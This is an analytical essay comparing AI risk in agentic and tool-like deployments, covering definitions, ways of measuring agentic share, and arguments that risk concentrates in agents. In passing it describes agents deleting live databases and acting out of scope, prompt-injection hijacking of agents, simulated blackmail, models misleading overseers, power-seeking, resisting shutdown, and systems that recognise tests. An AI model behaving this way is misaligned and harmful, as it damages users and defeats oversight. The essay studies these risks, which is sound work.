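# How AI risk depends on the mix of agentic and tool-like deployments

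## Tools, agents and kinds of AI risk

People deploy AI systems in two broad ways. In a tool-like deployment, the system returns an answer, a prediction or a plan, and a person takes any action that follows. In an agentic deployment, the system chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. Much office work could be done with either kind of deployment.

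A company can use the same AI model as a tool or as an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. With the tool, a clerk pastes in the invoice and the model drafts a payment instruction with the payee, account number, amount and date. The clerk reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and enters it at the bank. An agent connected to the company's mailbox, purchasing records and bank account can instead find the invoice, check it against the order and send the money, and the clerk sees the payment afterwards in the ledger. If the model gets one digit of the account number wrong, a clerk using the tool might notice before paying, though one who has approved hundreds of correct drafts in a row may check less carefully. The agent would send the payment before the clerk could review it, unless the company had added an approval step.

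Stein (2026) makes a similar distinction in *How are AI agents used?*, a study of the software functions that developers publish for agents. A language model on its own can draft a letter or recommend a stock, whereas an agent can send an email or make a trade.

### Karnofsky's distinction

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the contrast between tools and agents in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI, Karnofsky meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The institute hoped to make such a machine safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky objected that the institute had assumed the machine would have goals and act on them.

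On Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would score highest on some parameter P, given a body of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user by reporting what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. Here A is a route, D is the map and the traffic, and P is something like a short journey. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change the settings to see another, and still has to drive the route. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered aloud and so ran in what Karnofsky called "agent mode", but its programmers could just as easily have had it list its best candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky thought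 that wherever programmers can separate the calculating from the executing, they can replace the executing with a report. If he is right, developers and users largely choose the mix of tools and agents in the world.

In the 2012 sense, a tool leaves the acting to a person and also has no motive to deceive. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no overarching aim of its own and therefore no reason to trick its user, and that a much more intelligent tool would be the same. A modern chatbot leaves the acting to a person by construction, but whether it has a motive to deceive depends on what training has produced inside the model. The definition of a tool-like deployment given above requires only that a person acts, so meeting it does not show that the model has no such motive.

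Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* restates the case for tools with an example in which a superintelligent planner, asked to "prevent human suffering", comes up with two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases. An agent that ranked the killing first would carry it out. A tool would print both plans, and its user would pick the cure. Armstrong did not find this very reassuring, because a realistic plan would be a long string of small steps that the user could judge only through the tool's own summary. Karnofsky also expected advanced AI to be tool-like by default, but the definition of a tool does not depend on that forecast.

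### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model takes in text and returns text. By itself it cannot open a file or move money. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools, memory and a loop.

"Tool" unfortunately has a different meaning here from Karnofsky's. Engineers use it for a function that the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a bank's payment interface. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these functions as the main bridge between a model's internal reasoning and its actions in the world. The developer gives the model a written description of each function and its inputs. When the model outputs a properly formatted request for a function, ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the function and returns the result to the model as new input.

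Stein sorts the functions into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. An agent without action tools can still mislead its user, but it cannot directly damage anything outside itself.

The loop lets the system combine these calls to complete a piece of work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop as three repeated steps: planning how to make progress, acting with the available functions, and observing the outcome. Its definition of an agent excludes systems without such a loop. For the invoice, the loop might run as follows.

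1. The model's output requests a search of the mailbox. The harness runs the search and returns the invoice.
2. The next output requests the purchase order. The invoice turns out to be $40 higher.
3. A search of the contract shows that the supplier may charge $40 for delivery.
4. The model's output calls the payment function. The bank returns an error, because the supplier's account has closed.
5. Another mailbox search turns up a message with new account details, and the agent pays into the new account.

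Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes agents like this one from workflows, in which a programmer's code fixes the path and the model only fills in the steps. A workflow would probably have stopped at the bank's error and left the problem to the clerk. The agent got the invoice paid, which is why a company would want one. But a message announcing new account details is also a well-known method of invoice fraud, and a fraudster could exploit the agent's flexibility at step 5.

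Memory lets the loop run over longer periods. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents store notes outside the model and retrieve them when a later step needs them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on a widely used open-source agent, names memory, planning and tool use as three capabilities that make autonomous behaviour possible. In the invoice case, the agent might save the new account number for next month. If the number belongs to a fraudster, next month's payment will go to the fraudster too.

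How much an agent does between human decisions depends largely on how it is configured. Reid and colleagues note that the harness can include approval checkpoints, where the loop halts until a person agrees. The company could put one before every payment, only before payments above $10,000, or nowhere. A harness cannot make an agent competent, however. Reid and colleagues trace much of the recent improvement in agents to training in which developers reward a model for results that a program can check. That helps explain why agents do best at writing software, where errors surface quickly, and struggle more in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can check the result.

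### Four sources of harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides the harms AI could cause into misuse, mistakes, misalignment and structural risks. It groups harms by what drives them, because that determines which countermeasures might work. All four kinds can occur whether AI is deployed as a tool or as an agent.

Misuse means that a user deliberately gets the system to help cause harm, against the developer's intent. In tool-like use, somebody might ask a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with such weapons. Misuse of agents has already occurred. Stein notes that attackers exploited general-purpose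 code-running tools for cyber espionage in 2025. Stein also counts as misuse the cases in which criminals manipulated agents into handing over cryptocurrency. These cases do not fit the DeepMind definition well, because the adversary need not be the user, who may well be the victim. One way to manipulate an agent is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the system will read. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that prompt injection against a chatbot may produce only misleading text.

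Mistakes are harms that a system causes when nothing in the information available to it indicated that its output would do damage. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. Those are mistakes in tool-like use, and they hurt someone only if a patient or doctor follows the answer. For agentic use, Stein lists cases of agents deleting live databases. Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause much less severe harm than misuse or misalignment because, they argue, ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. But they count only harm to humanity as a whole as severe, so their argument has little bearing on harms like lost databases.

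In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" loosely, so that it covers even a bias the model picked up in training. In their example, which is tool-like, a model gives confident answers that pass human overseers' checks, although it has the information to tell that they are wrong. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to do this. Stein gives an agentic example, in which misaligned agents blackmailed their users. The first example is hypothetical and the second happened in simulations, so neither can be used to estimate how often misalignment does harm in ordinary use.

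Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. If AI agents acting for customers of many banks all withdrew money at the same moment, they could cause what Stein calls an "agent bank run", though Stein adds that structural risks from agents remain mostly theoretical. Tool-like systems create structural risks more slowly. People tend to trust automated advice without enough scrutiny (automation bias), and Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes without any system seizing it.

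The four kinds of risk overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If the message with the new account details was forged, the lost payment resulted from both an outsider's crime and an agent's mistake.

### Expected harm and worst cases

To say that one system is riskier than another, one has to combine how likely its harms are with how bad they would be. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the products:

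expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

For a system in continuous use, a hazard rate is often easier to work with. It is the expected number of harmful incidents per deployment in a given period. A deployment's expected harm per year is its yearly hazard rate times the average harm per incident.

Expected harm is a sensible measure, but it can hide the risk of a very large loss. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the clerk who uses the drafting assistant misses 200 wrong payments a year, that each costs the company $1,000, and that the total hardly varies from year to year. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. Suppose also that the agent makes no small errors, but that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault in it costs the company $100 million. Its expected harm is $100,000 a year, half the assistant's.

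The order reverses if we compare expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, here the worst 1% of years. The assistant costs about $200,000 in those years, as in any other. The agent causes the $100 million loss in a tenth of those years and no loss in the rest, so its average is $10 million, fifty times the assistant's.

| | Drafting assistant | Payment agent |
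|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 200 | 0.001 |
| Loss per incident | $1,000 | $100 million |
| Expected harm per year | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | about $200,000 | $10 million |

Which ranking matters depends on who bears the loss. Expected harm is a reasonable measure for an insurer that covers thousands of unrelated companies, but not for a company that would not survive a $100 million loss. A tool can also pose a rare risk of disaster, as when a chatbot that almost never gives anyone usable help with a pathogen does so once.

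Nobody knows how likely the most extreme outcomes are. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible, as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. Some experts find it implausible, while others take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously. If one person puts the chance at one in ten and another at one in a million, their estimates of the expected harm will differ by a factor of 100,000, even if they agree about everything else.

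The mix of deployments raises two questions. The first is whether agentic deployments account for most of the risk or tool-like ones account for a large part as well. The second is how aggregate risk, the risk from all deployments taken together, changes as the agentic share rises. That share can be measured in systems, requests or actions, which need not move together. Answering the first question does not settle the second, because agents might carry more risk apiece and still lower the total if they took over work that people and assistants had been doing worse. Whether the total rises or falls can also depend on how risk is measured. For example, a company that replaced the assistant above with the agent would halve its expected harm but multiply its expected shortfall by fifty.

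## What counts as an agentic deployment, and a share of what

Anyone who reports an agentic share has to decide which deployments to call agentic and what to count. Classifying deployments is difficult because a system can be agentic to different degrees and in several respects. The choice of what to count can also change the result. In an invented company described below, agents account for 3% of a week's AI use when measured by requests and 97% when measured by tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

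### Dimensions of agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists characteristics that make a system more agentic, such as affecting the world without a person in between, or reaching a goal without instructions on how to reach it. It does not try to draw a line between agents and other systems. In its example of a literature review, a researcher using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and compiles the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching and compiling itself.

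Stein uses three dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to complete tasks without outside direction, such as follow-up prompts from a person. Goal complexity is the ability to pursue a high-level objective over a long period by breaking it into parts and adapting the plan. The action space is the set of actions the system can take in the world.

A system's tools determine its action space. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, or supplies a browser or code-running tool with the right credentials. Goal complexity depends mostly on the underlying model and its memory. Stein attributes autonomy to how the system is configured. Alexa and Siri ask for a person's input at most steps because their makers set them up that way, whereas a user can set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to take many steps from a single prompt.

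Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design. Two programmers can run the same version of Claude Code, one approving every command and the other letting them all run without approval. A model that often stops to ask questions will act less autonomously for both of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose the level of autonomy without changing the model, its tools or its environment.

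A system can score high on one dimension and low on another. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. It has more autonomy but a smaller action space than an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback. Chan and colleagues call factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because they work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

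In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade each system on four dimensions instead of giving it a single score. The dimensions are autonomy, goal complexity, generality (the breadth of tasks a system can handle) and efficacy, which combines how much a system can affect its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 out of 5 for autonomy and efficacy but 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3 for all three, and both systems get 4 for goal complexity. Which of the two is more agentic depends on how much each dimension matters.

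### Working definitions

Anthropic needed a definition it could apply to millions of records, so it defined an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling an outside service. An analyst can check this from a log. But the definition leaves out autonomy, so it covers both systems that ask permission for everything and systems that never ask.

Other uses of the word are broader or narrower. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people apply the term even to systems that answer a single prompt, and vendors have a commercial reason to stretch it. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents working on a complex objective, so a coding agent working alone would be an "AI agent" but would not be counted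 as "agentic AI".

Definitions by level try to keep more of the spectrum. Mitchell and colleagues build theirs around who controls the flow of the program. At the bottom, the model's output is simply printed. Higher up, the model picks which of two branches the program follows, then which function to run and with what inputs, then whether to continue to another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Feng and colleagues build their five levels around the user's role:

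1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is blocked or about to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot steer it.

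The two scales can disagree about the same system. A coding agent that writes and runs its own scripts comes near the top of the first, even if its user reads and approves every script, which would pull it well down the second. (Mitchell and colleagues do reserve "fully autonomous" for code that goes beyond predefined constraints.)

### Scoring agents from their code

Measuring an agent's autonomy usually means running it, which is slow and can be dangerous. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead scored the code that connects the model to its tools and users in applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Two of their five attributes concern impact: what actions the system can take, and whether it runs in a restricted environment. The other three concern oversight: whether the interactions between agents have a fixed course or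 limit, how often the system consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

Much of the evidence for whether a deployment is agentic is in its configuration. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values: with "always", the agent asks for input after every step; with "terminate", it continues until a person ends the run; and with "never", it runs without waiting for anyone. Another setting determines whether the agent can run arbitrary code, and a third determines whether that code runs inside a container that shields the host computer.

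Three researchers scored ten applications as lower, middle or higher on each attribute. They rated eight "higher" for actions and seven "higher" for never consulting the user. Their overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.67 for the interactions between agents but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools that do not appear in AutoGen's standard settings. The low agreement on actions is a problem because the available actions largely determine what damage an agent can do directly.

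The code also cannot show how people use the agent. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and they conclude that it might depend on which actions require approval. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to capture how the user and agent interact. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then gives it increasing help until it reaches a chosen success rate. The minimum help it needs determines its autonomy level. But this seems to make the level depend on capability again, because a competent agent will need little help in the test however closely its eventual users supervise it. The settings people actually use are better evidence for counting deployments.

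### Hard cases

A chatbot with web search is an agent on Anthropic's definition, because a search calls an outside service. But searching only reads information, and the chatbot then gives its answer to a person, so it is a tool-like deployment in the sense defined in the first section, even if it runs forty searches before answering. However, a search query can carry a user's private data to somebody else's server. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scheme for rating companies' agents, scores the routes by which data can leave a system separately from the system's authority to act. Its checklist for agency nominally requires a goal, perception and action, but the scheme automatically drops the action requirement for types of system to which it does not generally apply, so a system that only answers questions can still qualify as minimally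 agentic.

A coding agent is harder to classify when it plans and carries out the work but needs a person to approve every action. If the programmer reads each command and sometimes refuses, the arrangement resembles an assistant that drafts payments for a clerk. If the programmer clicks "yes" two hundred times a day without reading, the agent is working with little human direction. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and list its prevention as an open problem. The two programmers' logs could look much the same except for the refusals. A statistician still has to pick one rule for classifying these deployments and state it.

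A count of agentic deployments can depend heavily on whether it includes recommender systems. A program that predicts which video a viewer will click next is tool-like on most readings. But Chan and colleagues note that YouTube, Meta and Spotify have deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Such a system can choose a long series of items to raise a measure like engagement, with nobody directing each choice, and its training may reward it for changing what its users want. It fits the definition of an agentic deployment, although all it can do is order a list. Facebook alone had almost three billion users in 2023, so such recommenders could make up most of any count by users. The figures below cover only systems built on language models.

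Some users do whatever a chatbot tells them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) cites the deployment of malicious code written by a model as an example of the harm that can follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a chatbot's environment "mediated" because a person has to turn the chatbot's outputs into effects. In their scheme, a system with comprehensive influence over a mediated environment scores 4 for efficacy, the same as one with intermediate control over a physical environment. A chatbot with an obedient user still counts as a tool-like deployment because the label depends on who carries out the action, even though the model has in effect made the decision.

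When one agent starts fifty sub-agents, it is unclear how many deployments to count, because there is one human user and one job but fifty-one running agents. Feng and colleagues allow an agent to be the user of another agent. That would make the lead agent a second user, which has no obvious value for measuring how many people rely on AI. Human oversight can also differ within the group. In two of the applications that Cihon and colleagues examined, one sub-agent consulted a person while the others worked without doing so. Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the risk tier of its riskiest member, which is sensible for choosing safeguards but doesn't settle how many deployments to count. The simplest rule is to count one deployment and report the number of running agents separately.

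### Possible denominators

Counting systems means counting products or installations, which suits a regulator who has to inspect them. Counting users measures how many people have adopted each kind of AI. A request here means one conversation or one job that a person hands over, so counting requests measures how much work people bring to AI. Counting tokens measures computing and, roughly, cost. Counting tool calls measures how often a system reached outside the model, and counting only action-tool calls measures how often it changed something. Decisions and the value at stake come closest to measuring harm, but they are the hardest to observe, because when a person follows a chatbot's advice, usually no log records it.

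"Request" needs particular care because in a provider's records it often means one call to the model, and an agent may make dozens of calls for one job. Anthropic cannot reliably link its business customers' separate calls into sessions, so it analyses individual tool calls. It acknowledges that this over-represents work with many steps, such as repeated edits to a file.

Tokens exaggerate long jobs even more. At every step, as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, a coding agent's model receives the whole conversation so far. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. Over n steps the model processes

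1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens.

For 50 steps this comes to 1,275,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 50,000. Storing the repeated text (caching) reduces the computation needed to process it but not the token count.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use by running eight models on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a multi-round conversation about code. Token use could differ by up to 30 times between runs on the same problem, and the runs that used more tokens were not reliably more accurate. In those runs, the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. A stuck agent can therefore raise the agentic share of tokens without getting anything done.

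### One company, seven shares

Suppose 1,000 people at a company use AI in a given week. Of these, 950 use only a chat assistant, and the other 50, all programmers, use only a coding agent. Each chat user has 20 conversations, and each programmer gives the agent 10 jobs. A conversation uses 2,000 tokens, and a job uses 2.4 million, or 1,200 times as many. Half the conversations include one web search, while each job involves 50 tool calls.

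Suppose also that one in five conversations leads the user to make a consequential decision, with $1,000 at stake on average, and that the agent makes two such decisions per job, with $300 at stake in each. All of these figures except the token ratio are invented.

| Denominator | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Users | 950 | 50 | 5% |
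| Requests | 19,000 | 500 | 2.6% |
| Tokens | 38 million | 1.2 billion | 97% |
| Tool calls | 9,500 | 25,000 | 72% |
| Consequential decisions | 3,800 | 1,000 | 21% |
| Value at stake | $3.8 million | $0.3 million | 7% |

The token share is also the most sensitive to its assumptions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), as quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, reports that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The company's agentic share by tokens would be 10% with a ratio of 4 and 28% with a ratio of 15. The ratio from software problems is appropriate for this company because its agents write software, but it would be a poor estimate for an agent that books meetings.

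If the table counted only calls to action tools, the agentic share would always be 100%, because people using the chat assistant carry out actions themselves. Such a count is useful for tracking how much agents do, but it cannot show how much of the risk comes from agents.

### Matching the denominator to the risk

A share is useful for estimating risk only if it is in the same units as the hazard. Suppose the coding agent damages something in one job in 1,000. At 500 jobs a week, the company should expect an incident every two weeks. Someone who mistook the token share for a share of requests would think that agents handled 97% of the 19,500 requests, and would expect about 19 incidents a week.

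For ordinary mistakes, decisions are the best unit to count, weighted by the value at stake if losses vary a lot. In this company, the chat assistant accounts for a negligible share of tokens but influences most of the money. Where nobody can observe decisions, requests are a reasonable substitute if the jobs are of similar size. Prompt injection requires a different count, because an attacker needs the system to read a planted message. Calls that bring in outside text measure that exposure, and calls to action tools measure how often a system could act on what it has read.

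The number of users matters for over-reliance and the gradual loss of human control, since both depend on how many people defer to a machine's judgement and how often. It is a poor measure of misuse by agents, because a group too small to noticeably change the user count can still attack many targets. Liu and colleagues cite a state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets in 2025, with the agent carrying out 80–90% of the operation.

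For structural risks, the relevant share may be the share within one sector. Whether agents could cause a bank run depends on the fraction of deposits they can move, and a national average across all uses of AI would be almost useless for estimating it. None of the seven denominators works well for severe misalignment, because one deployment with access to critical systems could matter more than a million that edit spreadsheets. An assessor would therefore want to know what the most powerful deployments can do, as well as how common agents are.

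Tokens are the weakest guide to any of these risks, but providers can count them easily, and the counts help forecast demand for chips and electricity.

### What a two-way split loses

The company's 97% also depends on what counts as agentic rather than tool-like. Suppose 30 of the 50 programmers approve every action and 20 approve none. A strict rule would count only the jobs of those 20 as agentic. A broad rule, close to Anthropic's definition, would also count every conversation that included a web search.

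| What counts as agentic | Share by requests | Share by tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only jobs without approval of each action | 1.0% | 39% |
| All coding-agent jobs | 2.6% | 97% |
| Anything that uses a tool | 51% | 98% |

The broad rule raises the agentic share of requests twentyfold but barely changes the share of tokens, while the strict rule cuts both by more than half. Two surveys could therefore report very different shares for this company from the same facts.

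A two-way split also hides changes within each class. If the programmers' agents went from ten-minute jobs on test files to day-long jobs on the live payment system, the share by users would stay at 5% while the possible damage grew. Averaging a system's risk scores can similarly hide a danger. Liu and colleagues score systems from 1 to 3 on twelve risk dimensions. An agent that scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 on everything else averages about 1.2, which looks safe, so they put any system with a 3 in the highest tier.

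Two classes are still convenient for arithmetic, and they mark a real difference in who carries out the action. A published share is much more informative if it comes with its cut-off and a breakdown by level of autonomy, including how many users have turned approvals off. A programmer can turn approvals off in the middle of a job, which moves the deployment from one class to the other under the strict rule, but a survey of installed software would not show the change.

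## The argument that risk is concentrated in agents

Risk is concentrated in agents if agentic deployments account for a larger share of the harm than of the use. People who hold this view rely on some mix of four claims: that agents act before anyone reviews the action, that their errors compound over many steps, that outsiders can hijack them through the text they read, and that a system planning toward a goal may seek power as a means to it. The case for catastrophe rests mostly on the claim about power, while the other three mainly concern kinds of losses that companies already report.

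Whether agents cause most of the expected harm depends on how much more harmful they are than tools, and the ratio required depends on what we count. In the invented company above, the coding agents handled 500 of the 19,500 requests in a week. They would cause more than half of the expected harm only if an average agent job did more than 38 times as much expected harm as an average chat conversation. If we count consequential decisions instead, the agents made 1,000 and the chat users 3,800, so an average agent decision would have to do more than 3.8 times as much expected harm as an average chat user's decision.

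### Acting before anyone reviews the action

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. But an agent with access to a bank account or a hospital's systems may act on the same false statement before anyone checks it, and the action may be hard to undo.

Mitchell and colleagues draw the most sweeping conclusion, that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all, because the risk to people grows with the control that users hand over. Risk does seem to grow this way in general, but autonomy only removes a check, and how much that check matters depends on what the system can access. For example, Feng and colleagues imagined an agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator, which would be very autonomous but close to harmless.

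Most working agents have access to more than a calculator. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of agents built for users. Eight worried that an agent would break its policies, which developers typically write into its prompt and which the model may not follow. The security team noticed one developer's IT agent because it was trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains all the other folders. Stein lists similar accidents in which agents deleted live databases before anyone stopped them.

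*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a larger survey of 202 technology and security leaders. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of respondents' organisations, and 29% reported a measurable impact. A research firm compiled the results for Cequence Security, a vendor with an interest in the results.

Even taken at face value, these percentages do not tell us how dangerous an agent is, because they come without a count of how much the agents did. Suppose that every organisation ran N agent jobs and that each job independently went out of scope with probability h. The chance that an organisation saw at least one such job is

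1 − (1 − h)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nh).

Setting this to 0.65 gives Nh ≈ 1.05. The survey is therefore consistent with about one job in 9,500 going out of scope if the organisations ran 10,000 jobs each, or one in 950,000 if they ran a million each.

It also has no comparable figure for tools. Nearly 79% of the organisations were running both agents and other generative AI, so in principle they could have reported how often an employee did damage by following a chatbot's advice. They would probably have undercounted, because a bad decision based on a chatbot's advice looks like any other bad decision, whereas an agent deleting a database is easy to notice. Lists of incidents are therefore likely to overstate agents' share of the harm, by an amount nobody has measured.

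The survey is better evidence about how long an agent's mistake can continue. Only 32.2% of respondents said that they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An agent can do a great deal in those hours. This supports the claim that a lack of review makes each error more harmful, however often errors occur.

A company can restore the review by making its agent wait for approval. Lee and colleagues found that developers did this and also restricted what their agents could access, but that such controls often removed the autonomy and flexibility that made the product worth having. A company can therefore get most of the safety of a tool, but its agent becomes less useful, and the safety benefit can be lost if reviewers approve actions without checking them.

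### Errors that compound over steps

Nineteen of the 35 IBM developers raised inaccuracy as a concern, and they thought it got worse when an agent worked through many turns alone. If each step fails independently with probability ε, and any error spoils the job, an n-step job succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n. At an error rate of 1% per step, a 50-step job succeeds 61% of the time and a 200-step job 13% of the time. One developer thought an IT agent that performed below 80% did more harm than good. To succeed 80% of the time on a 50-step job, an agent would need an error rate of at most about 0.45% per step.

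With a tool, a person sees each answer before asking for the next, and can stop an error from spreading. But agents can catch errors too, since they see the result of each step. If an agent catches and repairs a fraction c of its errors, the formula becomes

(1 − ε(1 − c))^n.

With an error rate per step (ε) of 1% and a recovery rate (c) of 90%, the 50-step job succeeds 95% of the time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems were still bad at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. They also reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents have since moved on to much longer jobs, which they could not complete if most errors were fatal. A failed job is also not necessarily harmful, since an agent that gives up and reports an error has mostly wasted money.

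The harmful errors are those that neither the agent nor anyone else notices. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes active files because their names match the word "old". Every command succeeds, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider, and its own checks will probably repeat the misunderstanding. Greater reliability may not reduce this risk per job, because users respond by handing over longer jobs. An agent with an uncaught error rate of 0.1% per step fails on a 500-step job about as often as one with a rate of 1% fails on a 50-step job, and its user has more work depending on the result.

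Compounding is therefore a reason to expect more harm from long unsupervised jobs than from short ones, but only a weak reason to expect more harm from agents as a class, because many agentic jobs are short.

### Hijacking through what agents read

Prompt injection works because language models do not reliably distinguish their instructions from other text they read, and agents routinely read web pages and other people's emails. Syed and colleagues describe a benchmark in which Zhan and colleagues ran 1,054 test cases against 30 tool-using agents. An agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in roughly one case in four, and more often when the attacker reinforced it.

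GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have since trained models to give trusted instructions more weight. Every case in the benchmark contained an attack, so one in four is the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent meets it. Most web pages contain no attack, so getting a hazard rate would require multiplying that chance by the number of attacks an agent meets in a year. A chatbot that searches the web reads many of the same pages, so its exposure may not be much lower than an agent's.

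But an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one works. Attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists a trick once will tend to resist it again, but attackers can vary the trick. A model that resists 99% of attacks could still be unsafe to give access to a company's bank account.

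The severity of a successful attack matters more to the comparison than exposure to attacks. A hijacked chatbot can mislead its user, but a hijacked agent can use every action tool it has. Among the claims about ordinary losses, this one seems to deserve the most weight, because the difference in severity follows from what an agent is, not from incident counts.

### Planning and the usefulness of power

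Money is useful both to someone who wants to cure a disease and to someone who wants to win an election. AI safety researchers call it a convergent instrumental goal, meaning a goal that helps with many other goals. Chan and colleagues note that many such goals involve power over one's surroundings and other people. The fear is that an AI system that plans well enough will pursue these goals too, and will resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task.

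Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a capable system seeking power would differ from an ordinary malfunction because it would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup. The damage from a power-seeking system could therefore keep growing after people had noticed it.

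Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, group agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning under the name "Property X". They compare it to the carbon intensity of a power supply. A power station seriously harms the climate only if it is both large and dirty. Likewise, they think AI becomes hard to control when it combines great capability with a high degree of Property X.

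Their ratings of existing systems show that this is a different question from who carries out the action. They rate Tesla's self-driving software "none/low", because it plans only over short periods in a narrow domain, and ChatGPT "low/medium", because it might model its users' preferences. Yet the car acts on the road by itself, while ChatGPT in 2023 mostly returned text. A crash caused by the software would be harm from unreviewed action, but not from seeking power.

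The experimental evidence is suggestive at best. Chan and colleagues cite work by Perez and colleagues, who found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. The simulated blackmail that Stein reports is closer to pursuing a goal, but designers can build simulations to make bad behaviour likely.

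A sceptic can accept that power is useful for most goals and still doubt that agents will seek it. An agent that has to book a meeting by this afternoon has no time to benefit from a larger budget. Training can also penalise power-seeking, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that strong penalties would do much to prevent it.

But training can penalise only what the trainers observe. Carlsmith recounts a simulated-evolution experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from replicating too fast. Ofria's program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause their replication until it was over. Selection alone produced this behaviour, without any planning by the organisms. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more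 often than they did, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. The meeting-booking agent is also a convenient example for the sceptic, because customers want agents that run projects for months as well.

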